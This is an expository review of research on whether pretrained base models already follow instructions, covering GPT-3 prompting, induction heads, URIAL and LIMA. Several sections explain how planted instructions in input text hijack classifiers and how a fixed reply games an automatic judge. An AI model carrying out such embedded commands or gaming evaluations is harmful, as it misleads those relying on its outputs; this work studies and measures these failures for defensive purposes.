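# Whether instruction following is latent in pretrained language models, and whether fine-tuning into a classifier removes it

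## What it means for instruction following to be latent, and how that can be tested

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers pretrain the network by running it over a very large body of text and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, Qwen3.8-27B, which turns the text so far into vectors of 5,120 numbers and uses the last vector to compute a score for each of about 248,000 tokens. To generate text, a program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

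A base model is a network that has been pretrained but not trained further to behave as an assistant. Pretraining rewards only likely text, yet considerable evidence suggests that base models are already close to following instructions and that it takes very little to make them do so. If so, the tendency may persist when a developer fine-tunes the model for a single task or turns it into a classifier that returns only labels. Developers run such classifiers on text written by strangers, which can contain commands.

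### How a base model treats a request

A reader expects a request for a tiramisu recipe to be followed by a recipe. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that, for a base model, a request for a cake recipe is also a natural continuation. Many web pages consist of one request after another, so a second request is a good prediction of what comes next. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, he said, the base model GPT-3 might produce explanations of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang.

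The same model will answer other questions without any help. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of France and ends with "Answer:". Text like this usually continues with the answer, so the model outputs "Paris". It responds less reliably to a request for a data record with one exact field name and no other text, because pretraining doesn't specifically penalize ignoring a constraint.

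A correct answer from a base model is weak evidence that it followed an instruction. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tests whether the instruction matters by changing only the opening line that states it, while keeping the passage, the question and the closing answer cue fixed. If the new line asks for something different and the output stays the same, the model was doing a familiar task and the instruction made no difference.

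The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the pretrained weights on a smaller, chosen set of data. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and good responses. With k pairs, it adjusts the weights to minimise

(1/k) Σ −log p(responseᵢ | instructionᵢ),

the average surprise of each good response given its instruction. Special markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model is still predicting tokens, only now in a setting where an answer always follows a request.

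OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions using human demonstrations and ratings, and wrote in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that this process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Its reason was that the tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. This suggests that the abilities were latent but doesn't prove it, since a small dataset may also teach a new ability that is easy to learn.

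### Three claims behind the word "latent"

People who call instruction following latent in base models may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

**Following under a plain prompt.** The strongest claim is that a base model does what it is asked when given only an instruction. If this were true for all instructions, the ability would not be latent. The claim would gain support if the model followed varied instructions without examples or further training. Continuations like the second recipe request count against it.

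Most of the evidence suggests that base models do not reliably follow instructions without further training. Hewitt and colleagues had a judge compare two base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and the base models won 2.4% and 4.7% of the time. Newer base models also have this problem. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked base models to list four properties of a concept, and in more than half of the outputs it could not identify four. The base versions of Gemma 3 12B and 27B stayed unreliable even with three worked examples in the prompt.

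A test for latent instruction following can give a false negative because of the prompt format. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when prompted in chat format, and attributes this to markers that the base model could not handle. Such a failure doesn't show whether the model can follow instructions. A test can also give a false positive if the pretraining text contained instruction data. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for one of their models, Llama-2-7B, so they repeated their experiments on OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included any.

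In the sense that best fits the word, instruction following is latent if a small intervention brings it out without teaching the skill. The intervention could be a prompt with a few examples, a short round of fine-tuning or a minor change to the output probabilities. The most telling test is whether the improvement extends beyond the kinds of request in the examples. If a handful of examples about travel and cooking leads a model to write cover letters on request, the examples are very unlikely to have taught it to write them. If the improvement is limited to the kinds of request in the examples, or grows only as fast as the amount of data, teaching is the better explanation.

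Before the intervention, the two cases can look exactly alike. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, make this point and propose to measure how much fine-tuning adds. Their quantity takes the model's loss on each training example when it first meets that example, subtracts the finished model's average loss on new examples, and adds up the differences:

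EDL = Σ [loss on example i before training on it − final test loss].

The sum estimates how many bits of usable information the weights gained from the training data. If a model learns a broad new behaviour from few bits, that suggests the ability was already latent in the pretrained model.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures how much adaptation a model needs for a task by the length of the shortest program that, given the model's weights, reaches a chosen score. Small datasets, small weight changes and clever prompts can all be expressed as programs, so the three kinds of evidence can be compared by length. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the measured lengths are upper limits.

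In their experiments on mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks. But pretrained models without post-training typically needed megabytes to gigabytes before performance levelled off, and post-training cut that drastically. The paper names no length below which adaptation counts as superficial, because its authors see no principled way to choose one. That seems right, and it means that some disputes over whether a base model "has" instruction following are about where to draw the line.

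Prompt examples that bring out instruction following in a base model can also influence the content of its answers. In *The Grounding Gap*, choosing two of the examples to stress one kind of property moved the base models' answers towards that kind by 6 to 8 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 for the tuned models.

**Representing which response fits.** The weakest claim concerns probabilities alone. A base model may give a tiramisu recipe a higher probability than a cover letter after the tiramisu request, while giving a second request a higher probability than either. It would then never write the recipe, although the link between request and recipe is in its weights. Hewitt and colleagues test for this by drawing two instruction–response pairs at random and checking whether

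p(response | instruction) > p(other response | instruction).

This held for Llama-2-7B in 80.4% of cases before instruction tuning and 77.4% after. For OLMo-7B, it held in 74.5% before and 74.3% after. If the instruction had no effect on a model's output, the model would score about 50%, and a score near that would refute the claim.

The result is solid, but a model can usually pass this test by matching topics. A tiramisu recipe shares its subject and much of its vocabulary with a request for one, which a randomly drawn response rarely does. A harder test would compare the recipe with a history of tiramisu, which matches the topic but not the kind of text requested. The ranking result therefore does not establish that a base model represents an instruction as something to carry out. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) proposes that stronger hypothesis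 and tests it with response tuning, which is fine-tuning on good responses with the instructions removed.

### Two ways to make a classifier

A classifier takes a text and returns a label from a fixed list, such as positive, negative or neutral. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2025) compares the two standard ways of making a classifier from a language model.

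One way to turn a language model into a classifier is to keep the layer that predicts words and train the model to output the label as text. The prompt contains the task, the permitted labels and the text to classify, and the training loss counts only the label's tokens. When the classifier is used, the program restricts its output to the permitted labels. *VRLLM* (2026) describes a very simple version, in which the model predicts a single token, 0 or 1, through its original output layer.

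The other way discards the word-predicting layer and puts a classification head in its place. The head is a small layer, often a single matrix W with one row per label. If s is the vector that the network computes at the last token, the label scores are

z = Ws + b,

where b is a list of constants, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. Such a model has no means of producing a word. Decision models, which read their question and answer options along with the text, use a variant of this design.

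On a five-class set of patent documents, Yousefiramandi and Cooney's best classifier with a head scored 0.860 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, and their best label-writing model scored 0.853. They found no statistically significant difference. In both methods, for nearly all the models, they froze the pretrained weights and trained only small added matrices and the output layers. The frozen weights still contained whatever the base model had learned about instructions, though the additions could change how much it affected the output.

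### Why only the label can show it

An embedded instruction is a command placed inside text that the model is meant to treat as data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) tests models with harmless embedded instructions. In one of its 9,160 test items, the model must judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the passage ends with a request for the name of a group of crows. If the output contains the word "murder", the model has carried out the embedded request. Phi-3 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 both produced the word, while two Gemma models gave only the sentiment. The separation score is based on the items where the model produces the expected word when the request is among its real instructions. It is the share of those items where the word is absent when the request is in the data instead. The score doesn't depend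 on whether the model judged the sentiment correctly.

This probe does not work on a classifier. Even if the network worked out that the answer to the question about crows is "murder", a three-label head has no output for that word, and a model restricted to writing labels cannot write it. The output would still be positive, negative or neutral. An embedded instruction can therefore have a visible effect only if it asks for a particular label.

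Keeping the word-predicting layer and reading the classifier's text does not solve this problem. In *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on classification alone and kept asking it for text in a set format. Its written labels agreed less and less with its classifications from the start of training, and after the eleventh pass through the training data it produced almost nothing but strings of word fragments. The model had lost the ability to write, so its text could not show whether commands in its input still influenced its classifications.

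### The measures and their blind spots

**Greedy decoding** means always taking the most probable next token. It makes outputs repeatable, and Hewitt and colleagues choose it because it shows when following the instruction is the model's most likely course at each step. But it doesn't show how close a model came to following the instruction when it fails. If a base model gives 40% to a word that opens a second request and 35% to one that opens the recipe, greedy decoding returns the second request every time, just as it would if the model gave the recipe no chance.

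**Win rates** come from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains the calculation. Two models answer each instruction, and a judge model (GPT-4 Turbo in that paper) gives the probability that it prefers one model's answer. That model's win rate is the average of these probabilities, so equal models score 50%. The public leaderboard compares every model with GPT-4 Turbo, whereas Hewitt and colleagues compare each altered base model with an instruction-tuned version of the same model. A base model's 2.4% therefore measures its quality relative to the tuned version, not the share of instructions it followed, since a relevant but clumsy answer usually loses. According to Hewitt and colleagues, models that give reasonable responses score above about 10%.

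The judge rates longer answers higher. Dubois and colleagues found that one model's win rate rose from 22.9% when it was asked to be brief to 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. To correct for this, they fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero. After the correction, the same model's win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%.

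Some length bias remains even in corrected win rates. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one from 23% to 29% by varying the requested length. According to *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), the correction also needs both long and short answers from each model, and a base model that rambles on every instruction may not produce short ones. Judges can also fail completely. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports an 86.5% win rate for a fixed reply unrelated to any instruction. Differences of a few points are therefore weak evidence, but a jump from 2% to 40% is hard to attribute to length.

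For classifiers, the measure is the **hijack rate**, the share of inputs on which planted text changes the answer to the one the planter chose. The rate depends on which inputs are counted. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) counts targeted successes only among cases that qualified on the clean text, and separately reports how often the answer changed at all. With only two labels, targeted changes can't be separated from other changes, because any change, even one caused by confusion, produces the planter's choice. Planted text can also affect the answer through its ordinary content. A gloomy sentence can make a review more negative without commanding anything, so a fair test needs a control text with similar words and no command.

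A low hijack rate also doesn't prove that a model is immune. In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026), one planted note changed none of 192 answers that a Microsoft decision model gave about film reviews, and another changed 104. Planted text can also shift the probabilities without changing the top label. A hijack rate doesn't count these shifts, but *Decision Hijacking* measures them separately.

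## GPT-3 and how in-context learning emerges during pretraining

OpenAI released GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion weights, in 2019. Its training text came from about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Radford, Wu and colleagues argued in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that such pages teach a model more than language because they also demonstrate tasks. One page, for example, demonstrates translation by quoting a man who hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". A model that recognises that a translation is coming will predict the next word better, so pretraining rewards it for working out which task a text demonstrates.

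To test this on summarisation, they put "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and kept the first three sentences GPT-2 generated. They scored these with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. GPT-2 averaged 21.4 with the marker and 15.0 without it, so the marker changed what the model wrote. The summaries were still poor, since three random sentences from the article scored 21.0. "TL;DR:" is also hardly an instruction, because people on the web write it just before a summary, which makes a summary the most likely continuation.

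### Zero, one and many examples

The next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, left those weights unchanged and specified each task in the prompt. In the zero-shot condition the prompt held no examples, only a description of the task or a question. The one-shot condition added one worked example, and the few-shot condition added as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100. On three sets of factual questions, GPT-3 answered these shares correctly:

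| Benchmark | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| WebQuestions | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Natural Questions | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |

The few-shot TriviaQA score comes from the official test set and the other two from development data, so the gain from one-shot to few-shot in that row is approximate. Even the zero-shot score was well above the 50.1% of T5-11B, a smaller model fine-tuned on such questions.

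The TriviaQA prompt consisted of "Q:", the question and "A:", like the earlier prompt about the capital of France. It contained no instruction, so the 64.3% is weak evidence about whether GPT-3 could act on a request.

The gains from adding examples are more informative, because the examples concerned other questions and so could not supply the missing facts. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unfamiliar to GPT-3, and that the examples let it adapt. If so, GPT-3's weights already held much of the knowledge behind the rise from 14.4% to 41.5%, but a prompt without examples failed to bring it out.

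Examples in the prompt can also show the model what kind of text to continue. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the opening sentence of a news article, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies. With three earlier articles in the prompt, it wrote news. In LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the passage doesn't indicate that it should end after the next word. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples and 86.4% with several fill-in-the-blank examples. With only one example, it scored 72.5%, perhaps because a single example doesn't establish a pattern.

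Brown and colleagues ran the same tests on seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million weights. Larger models often gained more from examples, with a wider gap between their zero-shot and few-shot scores. Brown and colleagues left open whether the examples teach GPT-3 a new task or help it recognise one it learned in pretraining, and thought the answer might vary by task.

### Examples with the wrong answers

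If a model learns a task from its examples, wrong answers in those examples should teach it the wrong task. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tried this with six models, from a GPT-2 with 774 million weights up to the base version of GPT-3. Their 26 datasets covered classification and multiple choice, including sentiment, paraphrase and hate speech. A prompt held 16 example texts x with their labels y, followed by a new text, and the model's answer was the label with the highest probability:

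answer = argmax over permitted labels y of P(y | x₁, y₁, …, x₁₆, y₁₆, x).

They then replaced every label in the examples with a random one from the permitted set. They also repeated the experiment with a second scoring method, which measures how probable the text is given each label.

Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with average drops of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and scores generally stayed well above those without examples. Some of the drops were small because, under the first scoring method, three of the models were hardly better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels. When every label was wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points in classification but kept 97% of its gain from examples in multiple choice.

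Changing other parts of the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the first scoring method, but by almost nothing under the second. Scores barely improved beyond eight examples, whereas a network that had to learn a rule from labelled data would normally keep improving.

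The most likely explanation is that the model learns from the examples what kind of text and which answers to expect, then connects them using an association from pretraining, such as the one between gloomy reviews and the word "negative". This supports the idea that the skill is latent, but it also means that the model can succeed by recognizing a familiar task, without working out what the prompt requires.

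### Instructions that ask for something else

A year earlier, Webson and Pavlick (2021) had varied the instruction instead, in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* The task was to answer "yes" or "no" to whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates for presenting the two sentences. In good templates, they asked whether the second sentence could be inferred from the first. In misleading ones, they asked something else, such as whether the text was sports news, and in irrelevant ones they inserted a remark about boiling bonito flakes. For every template, the correct answer was still the one for the inference task.

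With 16 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 did about equally well with good, misleading and irrelevant templates, but it did worse than chance when the two sentences appeared together with no extra text. Adding text between them therefore helped, but its meaning made no practical difference. The other models in the study also scored about as well with some of the bad templates as with good ones, but Webson and Pavlick had fine-tuned those models on the examples, so only the GPT-3 result is about prompting alone.

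This result is weaker evidence against instruction following than it appears. Sixteen consistent examples already specify the task, so a good instruction adds little and a misleading one contradicts the examples. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) explains that the test assumes a model that read prompts as instructions, as people supposedly do, would score much higher with good prompts than with misleading ones. But a person who had seen sixteen inference questions with answers might also ignore a misleading prompt about sports news.

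The test is fairer without examples, because the instruction alone has to specify the task. GPT-3 scored only marginally above chance in this setting, too low for differences between templates to mean much. T0++, which was instruction-tuned on many datasets, was the only model whose scores differed significantly between all the kinds of template, and even it did surprisingly well with bad ones.

A test that changes the instruction to see whether the output changes therefore has to leave out examples that already settle the task.

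### How a network completes a repeated pattern

All these models are transformers, networks that process text in layers containing many small units called attention heads. At each token, a head computes a weight for every earlier position and copies in a mixture of information from those positions, mostly from the ones with the highest weights. Two heads working in sequence can complete a repeated pattern.

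Suppose a story has mentioned Ottoline Brask once and has now reached "Ottoline" again, with each name being one token. An attention head in an early layer has already copied the identity of each token into the vector of the token after it, so the vector at "Brask" contains the information that "Ottoline" came before it. At the second "Ottoline", a head in a later layer compares the current token with this information at each earlier position. The best match is at "Brask", so the head gives that position most of its weight, copies that token's identity and raises the probability that "Brask" comes next.

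The second head is an induction head. It works even for names that never occurred in the training text, because it relies only on a match within the prompt. Novels, code and tables are full of repeated strings, so a network with an induction head predicts them better. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, credit Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) with establishing induction heads as the copying mechanism of in-context learning, and with describing a phase change, an abrupt shift during training, in which the heads appear.

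A network cannot classify a new sentence by literal copying, because the sentence has not appeared earlier in the text. It would need to match by meaning. Gao and Gao traced how three base models with three to four billion weights do this.

### Matching by meaning

In experiments with invented labels, the prompt lists sentences followed by labels such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for complaints, then ends with a sentence for the model to label. The model cannot have learned during pretraining that "foo" marks pleasant sentences, so it must use the examples to answer correctly. This removes the ambiguity in Min and colleagues' experiments, where the labels had ordinary meanings that the model could have known from pretraining.

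In Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, about twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example sentence into the vector of the label that follows it. The vector at a "bar" token then contains both the label and the fact that it followed a complaint. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in later layers compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the labels that match. They do what an induction head does, but they match classes instead of tokens. Disabling twenty of them cut the model's preference for the right label by 0.74 nats, while disabling twenty random heads from the same layers changed almost nothing. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a difference of one nat makes one label about 2.7 times as probable as the other.)

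The network also has to avoid copying labels when there is no pattern to follow. The weights of a head must add up to one, so a head with nothing to copy still has to put its weight somewhere, and these heads put it on the first position of the prompt. Gao and Gao describe the share of a head's weight that goes to matching labels as

m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S),

where N is the number of labels in the prompt, n is how many of them match, L is the score of a match, S is the score of the first position and r covers everything else. Labels that don't match score zero. When S is high, m is small and the head copies little. In Qwen, sixteen early heads detect whether any label has occurred twice, and the resulting signal lowers S relative to L. With one example per class the model gave the right label about 20% of the time, with two 60 to 80%, and with six 96%. The formula predicted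 most heads well within one prompt length but failed on longer prompts.

These experiments also help explain why random labels reduce performance so little. Gao and Gao gave the models prompts whose labels were real words, such as "animal" and "food", and then swapped the two words. By comparing the results, they separated the part of the model's preference that followed the examples from the part that followed the meaning of the words. In Qwen3-4B the two were nearly equal, at 2.87 and 2.52 nats. When the labels are random, the examples contain no rule to follow, but the model can still use the words' meanings.

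Consistently swapped labels still follow a rule, and larger models follow that rule more. Across four Qwen3 base models, the preference for the answer implied by the swapped labels rose from −0.03 nats at 0.6 billion parameters to +1.05 nats at 8 billion. Min and colleagues' result therefore does not show that base models ignore the labels in their examples.

At least in Qwen3-4B, the same heads remain in use after the model becomes an assistant, and later training amplifies a mechanism that pretraining built. The influence of the examples and that of word meaning were both stronger in the instruction-tuned version than in the base model, by nearly the same factor of about 2.5. A set of 189 heads that Gao and Gao had identified in the base model still accounted for 79% of the influence of the examples.

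### The order in which the abilities appear

Gao and Gao tested for three abilities in OLMo-2's published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during pretraining. Each prompt contained four labelled examples, with either two labels used twice each or four different labels used once each. They tested six checkpoints of the model with 1 billion weights, from 21 billion to 4 trillion training tokens, and five of the model with 7 billion weights, from 42 billion to 3.9 trillion tokens.

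| Ability | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | At the first checkpoint (21 billion tokens) | At the first checkpoint (42 billion tokens) |
| Withholding a label when none repeats | Between 315 and 839 billion tokens | At the first checkpoint |
| Retrieving the label by class | Never | By 630 billion tokens |

Withholding means that the model's top prediction is not a label. On prompts without repeats, the smaller model still predicted a label 60 to 73% of the time at its first three checkpoints, but only 3 to 17% of the time at its last three. Retrieval by class means that the model gives the right label a higher probability than the wrong one on those same prompts. A model can do this while withholding, because another token can be more probable than both labels.

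Gao and Gao conclude that copying comes first, withholding second and retrieval last, and note that each step depends on the one before. The order is plausible, but neither model shows the whole sequence. The smaller model learns to withhold after it learns to copy but never learns retrieval, while the larger one could already copy and withhold at its first checkpoint and learns retrieval later. Each measurement also uses just thirty prompts, and accuracy at 630 billion tokens was only 67%. Still, it seems safe to say that matching by meaning takes far more training, or a larger model, than copying a repeated label.

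The training data can determine whether a model learns when not to retrieve a label from its prompt. Gao and Gao trained transformers with 3.4 million weights from scratch on an artificial version of the task. When the examples always predicted the answer, the networks learned to retrieve labels but never developed the signal that switches retrieval on and off. In another version, the answer was unpredictable unless a label had repeated. Four of five networks learned this version, and all four developed the signal. A network that follows its prompt only under some conditions may have learned from its training text when following the prompt helps.

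The abilities to start a task and to continue it can also emerge at different times in training. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on interleaved number sequences, each with its own hidden rule and label. When a label reappeared, the network had to resume the matching sequence. It learned to continue a resumed sequence well before it learned to predict the first value from the label alone, which took more than 10 million training examples. When the researchers replaced the label with that of a different sequence, the first prediction was wrong but the later ones were almost unaffected, because the network based those on the preceding values.

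Daniels and colleagues found a similar gap in checkpoints of OLMo, which learned to continue a translation task before it learned to start one. They did not test instructions, but if the same is true of them, a base model could be good at continuing a reply but bad at starting one.

### Learning from examples and obeying an instruction

In-context learning covers two abilities that are easy to confuse. In one, the model infers a task from worked examples. In the other, it does what a sentence tells it to do, with no example of the result. Brown and colleagues' word puzzles allow a direct comparison, because the prompt contained an explicit request to unscramble the letters and write the word. GPT-3's scores were:

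| Puzzle | Request alone | With one example | With 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Rotate the letters back | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Solve an anagram, first and last letters fixed | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |

GPT-3 solved many of the puzzles when the prompt included examples, but it rarely solved them from the request alone, even though the request was clear. Brown and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 learned to solve these puzzles from the prompt, since such puzzles are unlikely to occur much in ordinary text. If they are right, the skill was not latent, and the scores show that GPT-3 could learn quickly from examples.

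Translation is a clearer case of a latent skill. When prompted to translate Romanian sentences into English without an example, GPT-3 scored 19.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Adding one example to the prompt raised the score to 38.6. A single sentence pair cannot teach a model Romanian, so the ability must have come from pretraining, and the prompt without an example brought out only part of it.

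Stated instructions did help on the symbol-removal puzzle. Adding a task description to the examples improved GPT-3's score, and larger models made better use of the description. But the examples in that comparison already showed what the description meant.

Nearly all the evidence from these experiments concerns learning from examples. Min and colleagues varied the examples, and Webson and Pavlick's clearest result for GPT-3 came from prompts with sixteen examples. Gao and Gao exclude instructions from their account. Their mechanism retrieves a label that is already in the prompt, but a prompt that only requests a cover letter, without examples, contains no such label. To follow the request, the network must have learned in training to link the request's words to a kind of text.

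GPT-3 responds weakly to requests without examples, but newer base models may respond better because their developers often add instruction data during mid-training, the late stage of pretraining on selected text. Examples in the prompt might also bring out a general habit of answering requests, beyond the task they illustrate. URIAL, a fixed prompt containing a few sample requests and replies, tests this.

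## Prompting a base model to act as an assistant: URIAL and its critics

OpenAI tried something similar to URIAL as a baseline for InstructGPT, its instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) put a short text with a few examples before each customer's request and let the untuned GPT-3 continue. Two of them each spent an hour competing to write this text, and the team kept the version whose answers got the highest score from a model trained to predict human ratings.

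Hired raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with the prefix 71% of the time. The prefix helped about as much as fine-tuning GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from public collections of language tasks.

The test requests probably favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier versions of it. Plain GPT-3 did about as badly on requests written for GPT-3 itself, but that comparison didn't include GPT-3 with the prefix. An hour of trial and error may also have missed better prompts.

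### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), by a team led by researchers at Meta, proposed that "alignment", or training a model to behave as a helpful assistant, adds very little. Its superficial alignment hypothesis states that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people.

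If so, a small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 pairs of requests and responses. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The requests varied widely, but the responses were all written in the style of a helpful assistant.

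Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 requests. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model that the team had tuned from the same base model on 52,000 examples.

These comparisons measure response quality, but a smaller check by Zhou and colleagues bears more directly on the hypothesis about where the ability came from. They read 50 of LIMA's responses and found that 44 met the request, but 43 of the 50 requests resembled a training example in format. They therefore also assessed 20 requests with no such counterpart, and LIMA met 16. LIMA could also hold a coherent conversation without having seen one in tuning, though adding 30 sample dialogues made its conversations much better. Twenty requests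 is a small sample, but success on unfamiliar formats is what we would expect if the tuning examples brought out a general ability.

### Comparing the models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the effect of tuning in individual tokens. They gave a request q to a tuned model and recorded its greedy response o₁, o₂, and so on. At each position t, they gave the base model the request and the tuned model's response up to that point,

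xₜ = q + o₁ … oₜ₋₁,

and noted where the tuned model's next token, oₜ, came in the base model's ranking of possible tokens.

Llama-2-7B and its chat version ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions, averaged over 1,000 requests. The chat version's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2% of positions. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The base model also ranked most of the words that carried information first, such as "Chihuahua" in a response where that was the answer.

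The tokens that did change mostly concerned style and caution. They included openings such as "Hello" and "Thank", connecting words such as "However", the "1" that starts a numbered list, refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the start of "Remember", which introduces a closing reminder. Differences were largest in the first few tokens and shrank as the response went on.

Lin and colleagues conclude that base models already have the knowledge they need to follow instructions. The result supports this for factual knowledge, but it overstates how similarly the base and tuned models behave. The base model never had to start a response, because the tuned model had written everything before each position. After "Thank you for asking! The", almost any good continuation is an answer. A network may be able to continue something that it wouldn't start, as with the number sequences of Daniels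 and colleagues.

The percentage also treats all tokens as equally important. Many tokens are easy to predict, but a single changed token can decide whether an answer is right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama-2's chat version correctly adds up a bakery bill to $694. The base model's top choice for the first digit of the total was 8.

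### The URIAL prompt and its scores

If tuning mostly changes the opening and style of responses, a prompt might have the same effect. URIAL, short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment", is a fixed text of 1,011 tokens placed before every request. Its preamble describes a conversation with a helpful, polite and honest assistant that can refuse requests. Three sample requests follow, each with a response. The first is about types of renewable energy, the second asks the model to play a detective, and the third asks for help in hurting a friend, which the response declines while offering other advice. The responses address the question in a friendly way, give details, often in a numbered list, and end with a summary.

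Lin and colleagues tested the prompt on 1,000 requests, 200 of which probed safety. OpenAI models graded the responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. The averages were:

| Base model | Request in a simple template | With URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

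Llama-2-7B fell behind its tuned version mainly on safety. On helpfulness alone, it scored 4.22 with URIAL and the tuned version scored 4.10.

The style of the examples mattered a lot. With a few plainly written examples and no preamble, Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18. Its responses were also shorter, at 87 words compared with 200 under URIAL, so some of the difference may reflect the judge's bias toward long answers. The topics mattered less, since three different examples in the same style gave Mistral-7B almost the same average, 4.64.

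The scores are good evidence that the knowledge in the responses came from pretraining, but weaker evidence that a prompt can replace tuning. Lin and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and software agents.

### Newer models and follow-up questions

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, a set of 80 demanding requests that each have a follow-up. GPT-4 grades the responses from 1 to 10. Lin and colleagues had taken only 8% of their requests from this set. Five of the nine pairs of models that Zhao and colleagues compared were:

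| Model | First request, URIAL | First request, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On first requests, URIAL beat the tuned version for only two models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, and Lin and colleagues had used both. Part of their result therefore seems to come from which tuned models they compared against. The next tuned Mistral, version 0.2, scored 8.06 on first requests, while its base model with URIAL scored 6.99. *RIDE* (2025) reports that a base model with restyled examples beat its tuned version on three datasets, but that base model was also Mistral-7B-v0.1.

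The prompt also falls short of tuning in a language with little training text. For models adapted to Basque, *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) found average scores of 2.98 for the base model alone, 3.99 with URIAL and 4.57 for the tuned version. URIAL nearly matched the tuned version at keeping to Basque but was further behind on answer quality.

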